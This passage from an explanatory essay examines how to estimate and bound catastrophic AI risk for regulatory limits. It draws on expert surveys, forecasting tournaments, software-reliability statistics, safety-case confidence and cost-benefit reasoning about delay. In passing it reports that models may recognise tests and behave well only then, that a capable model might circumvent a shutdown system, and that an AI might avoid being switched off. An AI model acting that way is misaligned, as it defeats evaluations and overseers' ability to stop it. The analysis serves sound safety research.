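where N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. The average loss per year is the expected number of catastrophes per year times the average loss from each.

Suppose the writers produce three scenarios and the underwriters give them these invented figures.

| Scenario | Expected frequency | Loss | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
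| AI-assisted attack on a payment system | Once in 20 years | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| AI-assisted attack on a power grid | Once in 200 years | $200 billion | $1 billion |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Once in 5,000 years | $20 trillion | $4 billion |

If the payment attack were the only one of these events that had happened, an estimate based on history would give $0.5 billion a year. Adding the imagined scenarios raises it to $5.5 billion. But nearly three-quarters of that total comes from the pandemic, for which the underwriters have the least evidence. If their estimate of its frequency is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the total could be from $1.9 billion to $41.5 billion.

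Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that, under certain assumptions about costs, their process gives more complete estimates than history alone. They also expect it to restrain exaggerated fears, because a detailed scenario shows every step needed for the disaster to happen. The proof can't show that underwriters would judge those steps well. Insurers learn to price floods partly by losing money when they get it wrong, but they couldn't learn to price human extinction this way because they would never pay a claim for it.

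### Surveys of AI researchers

The simplest method is to ask people directly for the probability. The largest published survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15 percent of those contacted. One group was asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent. The average was higher, at 14 percent, because a minority gave very high figures.

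Other respondents got slightly different questions. The median was again 5 percent when the question had no time limit, but 10 percent when it was about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. These medians can't both be right, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI might cause that outcome. The questions went to different people, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the narrower wording doubled the median when it should have lowered it.

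Publishing AI research also doesn't make someone an expert on catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. This idea is central to the case for worrying about loss of control. The experts who worried least tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek them out.

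Some specialists give far higher figures than the surveys. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, put the danger at roughly 50 percent in TIME in October 2026. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a highly advanced AI system. He named it after Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped assess the chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere.

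### A tournament between forecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, a US nonprofit, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 to find out whether people would change their minds after hearing the other side, which a survey does not test. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the tournament, which brought together 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about politics and economics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and finally argued in mixed teams. The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for persuasive written reasons.

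| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | AI experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10 percent of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 0.38% | 3% |

Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates. Forecasters who share information normally move closer together, so this suggests that the groups disagreed more because they weighed arguments differently than because one had facts the other lacked.

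The institute then recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them read and debate for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that both groups' median estimates barely changed. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent.

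The organisers also looked for questions that would be settled soon and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. The best one they found was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap. The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful and how quickly society would respond.

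### What later panels added

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute scored questions from the 2022 tournament that had short deadlines. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of about 10 percent, and experts about 25 percent.

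These misses weaken the case for preferring the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction, at least to the extent that that estimate depended on slow AI progress. They don't show that the experts' 3 percent is right, because someone can correctly predict how fast AI improves and still be wrong about whether it will cause extinction.

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute asked a separate panel of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The median specialist's estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Adding safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA lowered the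 estimate to 0.4 percent.

Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but researchers ran the test and found that a model released in April 2025 had already reached it. By the specialists' own reasoning, the higher figure already applied. The fivefold increase is still only a judgement, but a lift condition could use conditional forecasts of this kind because inspectors can check whether a capability or safeguard exists, even though they can't observe the probability.

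In 2025 the institute also began surveying a standing panel of more than 300 experts every month, mostly about developments whose outcomes will be known within a few years. Over time, the results should show whose forecasts deserve more weight.

### The spread compared with nuclear estimates

Yearly rates are easier to compare with the limits in earlier sections. The rates in the table are calculated as if the danger were the same every year, which is unlikely for a technology that changes so fast.

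| Group | Median | Equivalent yearly chance | Compared with 0.002 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the eight-week debate | 0.12% by 2100 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Slightly lower |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% by 2100 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 times as high |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 3% by 2100 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 times as high |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 5% in 100 years | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 26 times as high |
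| Worried group in the eight-week debate | 20% by 2100 | 2.9 × 10⁻³ | 145 times as high |

The comparison is rough because the proposed limit covers loss of control over a single model, while the medians cover the worst outcomes from all AI. Still, the sceptics could say that AI already meets the limit, and the worried group would put the risk more than a hundred times above it. If the British line for societal risk is extended to 8 billion deaths, all five figures are millions of times above it.

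Nuclear engineers also disagree, but worldwide counts of core damage in reactors that have run for decades differ by less than a factor of three. Disagreement about new designs is as wide as it is for AI, because the manufacturers' figures are hundreds or thousands of times below the historical average.

The medians in the eight-week debate differ by a factor of about 170, which is less than the largest gap in the nuclear dispute. Estimates vary this widely wherever there is no operating record. A new reactor will slowly build up a record of small failures and near misses that give evidence about the chance of a large one, but it is much less clear which AI incidents would count as near misses for extinction.

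### What the modellers say is unsolved

The European Union's code of practice calls for AI companies to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling, but according to Jackson and colleagues, there is no agreement on what those are. Their 2026 paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts. Its list of open problems comes largely from supporters of quantification, since its authors include leading developers of the ransomware models and of PRA for AI.

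Researchers have not settled which kinds of data a model should use, how much detail a scenario needs, how to combine several models of the same danger, or how many scenarios would cover enough of the possible harms. Coverage matters a great deal for a lift condition, because a total that leaves out half the dangers will be misleadingly low.

Other problems concern evidence. Researchers need better ways to get probabilities from experts, judge the quality of a finished model, and notice when one of its assumptions is no longer true. The remaining problems are institutional, such as who builds the models, who checks them, and how much companies must disclose. Jackson and colleagues argue that these can't be separated from the technical questions, because an outsider can't test a model without seeing the evidence used to build it.

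The paper covers only cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons and some forms of loss of control. It compares the scenario method with a proposal to set risk thresholds using a Bayesian network, but offers no solutions to the problems it lists.

### Do the numbers mean anything?

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on such figures at all. They call them "feelings dressed up as numbers" because they think the estimates rest on personal judgement, without relevant past events or a theory to support them. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from data on millions of similar drivers, but no set of past events resembles extinction by AI closely enough to be used this way. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from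 physics and observations of the sky, but no comparable theory describes how AI would affect society.

They also doubt that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions carries over to very rare events. The usual scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Suppose a forecaster says 1 percent for events whose real chance is 1 in a million. Each time nothing happens, the penalty is 0.01², or 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50 percent. A forecaster could therefore overestimate rare dangers ten thousandfold and still rank among the best. The rule would also barely penalize someone who said 1 in a million when the real chance was 1 percent, unless the event happened.

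Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They add that before a state restricts its citizens' freedom, it needs a justification they can reasonably accept, and that a guess by a small group of experts is not one.

Defenders of forecasting reply that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. A government that lets companies train any model they like, for example, is acting as if the danger were small. The writer Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that a probability is a useful way to say how likely someone thinks an event is, even if it can happen only once. Some people have shown skill at forecasting elections and wars, which are also unique events. Murray and colleagues argue that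 numerical predictions are easier to test. Almost any outcome would fit a prediction that AI will increase cybercrime "significantly", but if analysts predict a tenfold increase and losses stay flat, their model was clearly wrong.

The reply is convincing for events that are fairly likely or happen often, because forecasters can learn from their mistakes. It also supports using estimates to compare safeguards, as the biosecurity panel did. It is much weaker for a limit such as 1 in 50,000 a year. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions with probabilities between a few percent and near certainty, and nobody has shown that they, or anyone else, can distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million.

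Narayanan and Kapoor objected to using unreliable estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe to justify restricting AI. If a restriction could be lifted only when the estimated probability fell below a set limit, that unreliability would instead be a problem for developers. A company that wanted the restriction eased would have to produce a low estimate that its critics could believe.

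## How much evidence a very small probability needs

The most direct way to support a low estimate is to run a system many times and count its failures. This works well for a probability such as 1 in 100. For a yearly risk of 1 in a million, nobody can run enough trials, so developers have to rely on an argument that may be wrong.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that still fits a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 percent:

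(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If a surgeon has done an operation 100 times without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, this means that if the true risk were above the bound, the chance of such a record would be at most 5 percent.

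To show that a risk is below 1 in a million, testers need about 3 million trials without a single failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

| Limit | Failure-free record needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion per flight-hour (aviation) | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft that never lands |
| 0.002 percent per year (proposed for AI) | 150,000 years |
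| 1 in a million per year | 3 million years |
| 1.25 × 10⁻¹² per year (British societal risk line, extended to 8 billion deaths) | 2.4 trillion years |

According to Rushby's *What Is Software Assurance?*, the aviation figure comes from the goal that no aircraft of a given type should have a catastrophic failure during the fleet's entire life. Aircraft can at least build up flight hours in parallel. If 1,000 of them each fly 3,000 hours a year, they reach 3 billion hours in 1,000 years.

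Each year provides only one trial for a global catastrophe, because there is only one world. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would rule out only a yearly risk above 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even if a regulator pooled 100 AI models, treating them as interchangeable and independent, it would need 1,500 years without a catastrophe to support a yearly limit of 0.002 percent per model.

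Developers can test for smaller failures instead, such as an attempt to switch off a monitoring program, and automated testing makes 3 million trials practical. But a widely used model has far more than 3 million chances to fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that it handles a billion tasks a day and that one failure in a billion leads to a catastrophe. A failure rate of 1 in a million would mean 1,000 failures a day. To keep the risk of catastrophe below 0.002 percent a year, the model would have to fail on fewer than 1 in 18 million tasks. About 55 million tests without a failure would show that it does. But this calculation relies on the one-in-a-billion figure, which is also a very small probability that nobody has tested.

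### What software engineers found

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, set out the arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a control program with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Someone testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

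One possible shortcut is to extrapolate from earlier failure rates. As programmers test a program and fix the bug behind each failure, the failure rate falls in a fairly regular pattern. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to these results and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

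Redundancy can shorten testing only if engineers can assume that the redundant programs fail independently. For example, three teams might write separate versions of a program, with the aircraft following the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. When two researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers who can't assume independence have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

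Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely. If a program acts once a day and engineers can test each action in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to about 16 months. An emergency shutdown system might nearly meet these conditions, but a general-purpose AI model does not.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and has seen it run for t₀ hours without failure,

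P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours of operation without a failure justify assigning a 50% chance that the next thousand hours will also be free of failures, but only a one-in-a-million chance that the next billion will be. An observer who expects a million failure-free hours after a thousand-hour test must have already expected close to a million before the test.

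A good development method could justify believing that a system's probability of failure is very small, but only if the method had a long record. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of failure.

Other writers often cited this work as showing that no one could demonstrate a probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) replied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had proposed no fixed number, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing people can pay for. Faster computers had since made much longer simulated tests possible. As longer tests reduced the statistical doubt, it mattered more whether the simulation was realistic and whether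 the program judging the results was correct.

### How aviation responded

Aviation authorities kept the target of 1 in a billion per hour but did not apply it to software errors. The industry's software standard, DO-178, states that methods for estimating the probability of such errors "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level required. It instead prescribes how developers should write, check and document software, and sets stricter requirements where a failure would be more dangerous. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a similar judgement from a later standard.

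Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators required a very low probability but accepted evidence that could not establish it. In their 2011 article they added that little hard evidence existed on how well the prescribed practices worked. Some engineers they respected concluded instead that demanding such numbers wastes resources and tempts people to deceive themselves. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* that developers should show directly that a program does what they claim, whatever process they used. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, takes a middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He finds that engineers can quantify software reliability in some cases, and that in those cases engineers who only follow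 a standard may miss risk reductions required by the duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

Aviation can do without a measured probability partly because most new designs differ little from ones with long service records, and because authorities can ground an aircraft when a flaw appears. Frontier AI has no equivalent of DO-178, and a new model may differ greatly from the last one.

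### When the calculation itself may be wrong

If nobody can measure a very small probability, someone has to calculate it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), then at the University of Oxford, pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* that such a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. With a vertical bar for "given that",

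P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report provides only the first of these terms, P(X | A). Suppose it is 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or about 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report's authors refined their calculation until it gave 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

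A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations, even though a mistake can kill the patient.

There can be flaws in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from within.

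A flaw in the argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but a reported risk of 1 in a billion can fall by at most 1 in a billion, and it could rise by far more. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They accept that their own paper might be wrong too, but even someone who thinks there is a 90 percent chance of that should raise the estimate from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million.

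The weakest input is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and readers may have other reasons to think a catastrophe is unlikely.

### The collider debate

Kent criticised one safety argument for the RHIC collider because it did not address what risk was acceptable. The argument needed about 30 steps to reach a risk bound of 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the bound.

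Experts had missed a flaw in the safety argument for colliders. Physicists had relied partly on the fact that the Earth has survived billions of years of natural collisions. In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could never observe anything else, because nobody would be alive to record the Earth's destruction. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed. The correction revealed no danger, and their new bound of 1 in a trillion per year was 2,000 times lower than the old one.

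The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN would be harmless, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. The black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would keep their electric charge, and the Earth's survival under cosmic rays would show that they were safe. If they did lose their charge, they would either need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or black holes like them would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The probability may be that low if the physics is right, but nobody can be sure enough of the physics to justify such a small number.

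Ord and colleagues praised the three-part structure but did not think it settled the matter. Suppose people would accept an average of 1,000 deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the whole argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, though they admitted that nobody had much idea what the right figure was.

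### How sound an argument about AI would have to be

A flawed safety argument is more worrying for AI because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes, the probabilities people claim for a disaster are far from tiny.

The survey medians, converted to yearly rates, can serve as an estimate of the risk if a developer's argument is wrong. Dividing the risk limit by this estimate gives the highest probability of a flaw in the argument that a reader could tolerate.

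| Yearly risk if the argument is wrong | Largest tolerable chance of a flaw, for a limit of 0.002 percent | For a limit of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ (superforecasters) | 41% | 2% |
| 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ (AI experts in the tournament) | 5% | 0.3% |
| 2.9 × 10⁻³ (worried group in the debate) | 0.7% | 0.03% |

These averages may be too low for a model much more powerful than any before it. Still, the table suggests a careful argument might support a limit of 0.002 percent for many readers. A limit of 1 in a million would require more reliability than much published science has. For the extended British line, even a superforecaster would need the chance of a flaw to be below about 1 in 40 million.

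Developers usually present such arguments as safety cases. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in one, which claimed that an AI system posed no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacked the necessary abilities. To be 95 percent confident in a fragment with seven parts, all of which had to be true, they needed 99.3 percent confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They expected this to be very hard where a part depended on predicting the future. For the same overall confidence, a full case with 100 such parts would need 99.95 percent confidence in each.

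Even 95 percent confidence is too little when the possible harm is a catastrophe. Suppose a developer is 95 percent sure that the yearly risk is 1 in a million but sees a 5 percent chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 0.005 percent a year, more than twice the limit of 0.002 percent. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether there is a practical way to reach the confidence that catastrophic harms require. They still found the exercise useful because looking for doubts improved the safety case.

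### Why tests of AI count for less

The rule of 3/n assumes that the system stays the same, that the trials resemble real use and that the system doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. Any of these assumptions may be false for an AI system.

A clean record is evidence only about the model version that produced it, because a retrained version may have faults that the old one lacked. A company that releases a new model every few months therefore keeps restarting the count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that a model's abilities also depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect it to, and users will try combinations that no tester thought of. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can list and bound the ways a system may fail.

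Developers and outside evaluators have reported that recent frontier models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, passing those tests is no evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Suppose testers run 3 million trials without a failure, and the model recognises 90 percent of them. Only the other 300,000 count, so the upper bound on the probability of failure rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. If the testers don't know what share the model recognised, they can't calculate a bound.

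Engineers normally learn from failures, but Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that they may not be able to learn from losing control of AI more powerful than people, because the loss would be irreversible.

### Independent arguments

Developers can reduce the chance that a flaw undermines their conclusion by giving several arguments that don't depend on each other, as the physicists did for the LHC. Three independent arguments that each have a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong have a 1 in a million chance of all being wrong, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared mistake raises that to about 1 in 1,000. A developer might argue that a model lacks dangerous abilities, that it has no tendency to use them and that outside controls would stop it if it tried. All three arguments could fail together if they rest on tests that the model recognised as tests.

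At the AI experts' rate of 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ a year, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the arguments share a mistake leaves a risk of about 1 in 2.5 million a year. A 1 in 100 chance, which seems more plausible for such a young field, leaves about 1 in 250,000 a year. Good independent arguments might therefore support a figure of 0.002 percent, and conceivably 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people reproduce the results, and having one team estimate the risk while another tries to prove that the danger is real.

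### Conservative Bayesian methods

A Bayesian assessor can combine test results with other knowledge, but usually can't justify a complete prior belief. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only part of one, such as "I am 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the method then uses whichever prior consistent with this statement gives the least favourable result.

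An assessor who is already 90 percent sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 10 million needs about 830,000 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that it is below 1 in a million, instead of the 3 million needed without that prior belief. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that a strong enough prior could make the testing of driverless cars feasible. But the assessor has to justify the 90 percent. The method can support probabilities of around 1 in a million per task, but not per year, because the same calculation for a yearly risk of catastrophe requires 830,000 years without one.

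The method can also carry over some evidence from earlier use. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car that has a clean record in winter and an assessor who is 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios counted for about as much as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less. The car's software stayed the same, and the paper leaves software updates to future work, although they are the more important change for AI models.

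Salako and Muhammad (2026) warn in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that if records show that a system failed but not how, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously.

These methods are better suited to relaxing restrictions gradually than to lifting them in a single decision. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020), operators start with restrictions on a system and may relax them as its record in use builds confidence. An AI agreement could relax limits on the use of an existing model in the same way, but that model's record would be much weaker evidence about a larger model that nobody has trained yet.

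### Mathematical guarantees

A proof that a program meets its specification covers every possible input, so it doesn't depend on counting trials. Engineers still have to allow for a mistake in the proof or the specification. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) develops Littlewood's idea of treating a program as "possibly perfect" and estimating the probability that it is. If that probability is 99.9 percent, the chance that the program ever fails is at most 1 in 1,000, however long it runs. Over 50 years, this averages at most 0.002 percent a year.

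Engineers could plausibly claim this much for a small program with a precise job, such as one that cuts power to a computer cluster on command. They can't yet claim it for a frontier model, because nobody has written a mathematical definition of "does not cause a catastrophe" that a proof could use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) similarly argues that engineers should aim for "safe enough" rather than perfection in driverless cars, because the cars' software relies on imperfect machine learning to do a complex task.

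### Limits on what a system can affect

Engineers can also ensure that a system's failure would do little harm, so that they don't have to show that failure is very unlikely. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British guidance from 1991 that never allowed nuclear designers to assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to add separate safety mechanisms.

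Suppose an AI model needs stopping once in ten years, and a separate shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands. The chance that the model needs stopping and the shutdown system fails is then 1 in 100,000 a year, half the proposed limit. Engineers could test both figures in a reasonable time. The calculation holds if the model can't interfere with the shutdown system. A more capable model might look for a way around it, and if it succeeded, the failure would not be random. For a model that only sorts photographs of machine parts on an isolated computer, the possible harm is so small that even a very strict limit is easy to defend. But companies want restrictions lifted so that they can build far more capable systems and connect them to more of the world.

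Littlewood and Strigini suggest that when the evidence can't support the required figure, regulators could keep the system out of use or set a less strict requirement, at least for its early years. The regulators would then be making an open political decision about how much risk to accept, without claiming that the technical evidence proves more than it does.

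## Weighing AI risk against the cost of keeping restrictions

Regulators set industrial risk limits for activities that people want. Nobody would accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death from a plant that produced nothing. A sensible limit for AI therefore also depends on what people would gain from it and what they lose while a restriction stays in place. Researchers who have weighed these benefits against the risk mostly find that a chance of human extinction could be worth taking, at levels from about 1 percent to more than 90 percent depending on their assumptions. Even 1 percent is far above any limit borrowed from industry.

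### How benefits enter the numbers

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at UCLA, tried to infer from people's behavior how much risk they accept. Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* that society had found acceptable balances between benefits and accidental deaths by trial, error and correction, so accident records should show where those balances lie. For activities such as driving, flying and using electricity, Starr compared the estimated dollar benefit per person with the risk of death. People seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they chose the activity themselves. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people could accept eight times the risk from an activity worth twice as much.

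Otway and Cohen (1975) reworked Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences* and got different results. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8. Starr's curve for involuntary risks had only four points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no benefit. Without that point, the best fit had risk rising with the sixth power of the benefit. Starr's benefit estimates were also doubtful. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while the industry's output suggested no more than about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, that tenfold difference changes it by a factor of 1,000.

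The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues doubted that accident records show what risks people find acceptable. In 1978 they asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought that most current risks were too high, and the risks they perceived were only weakly related to the benefits. But they said they would accept more risk from activities with larger benefits. Their answers also depended on the kind of danger. In related surveys, people rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on how involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and catastrophic its risks were. Losing control over an AI system would also fit that description.

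Starr's general point, that people accept more risk for more benefit, is therefore better supported than the ratios. No formula converts an amount of benefit into an amount of acceptable risk.

The NRC avoided valuing electricity directly by comparing nuclear power with other ways to generate it. Its 1986 goal was for nuclear risk to be comparable to or lower than the risk from those alternatives, on the assumption that people will have electricity anyway. An AI agreement could use the same approach where a safer system offers similar benefits. If AI systems below the cap can find most of the same medical cures as a more dangerous system, there is little reason to allow the more dangerous one. If only a system above the cap can find them, somebody has to decide how much risk the cures are worth.

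### What ALARP would require

Under Britain's ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") duty, operators weigh risk against the cost of reducing it, but normally only when the risk is below an upper limit, which for the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. The AI experts' median forecast in the 2022 forecasting tournament implied a yearly extinction risk about four times that limit, so on that estimate developers would have to reduce the risk or stop. The superforecasters' median implied a risk about half the limit, so on that estimate costs and benefits could be weighed.

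In that band, waiting counts as a safeguard if researchers use the time to make AI safer, and developers would have to wait unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The operator of a mine or a chemical plant pays for its safeguards, but much of the harm from delaying AI would fall on sick people. A regulator that counts this harm has to weigh the deaths that waiting could prevent against the deaths it could cause.

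Bostrom (2026) stresses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year. Suppose that more capable AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, or 6.2 million a year, as soon as governments allowed it. Suppose also that safety research during a delay would lower the chance of the AI killing everyone from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. With 8 billion people alive, that reduction saves 8 million lives on average. If the delay lasts less than 8 ÷ 6.2 ≈ 1.3 years, it saves more lives than it loses.

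| Change to the example | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 years |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 3 months |
| Count years of life, with 10 for each patient saved and 40 for each person killed by AI | 5 years |
| Apply an ALARP disproportion factor of 10 | 13 years |
| Count the 10¹⁷ future people in Kent's calculation for particle colliders | 16 million years |

Future generations affect the answer so much because a delay of a few years would do them little harm, whereas extinction would prevent them from ever existing. For people alive today, the answer depends on how many lives AI would save and whose.

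All these inputs are guesses. If safety research achieved nothing during the delay, even a month of waiting would lead to deaths without making AI any safer. Waiting could also lead to fewer deaths than the example assumes. Bostrom points out that new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. If trials are the bottleneck, delaying AI by a year might delay cures by less than a year.

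### Jones's model of growth and extinction

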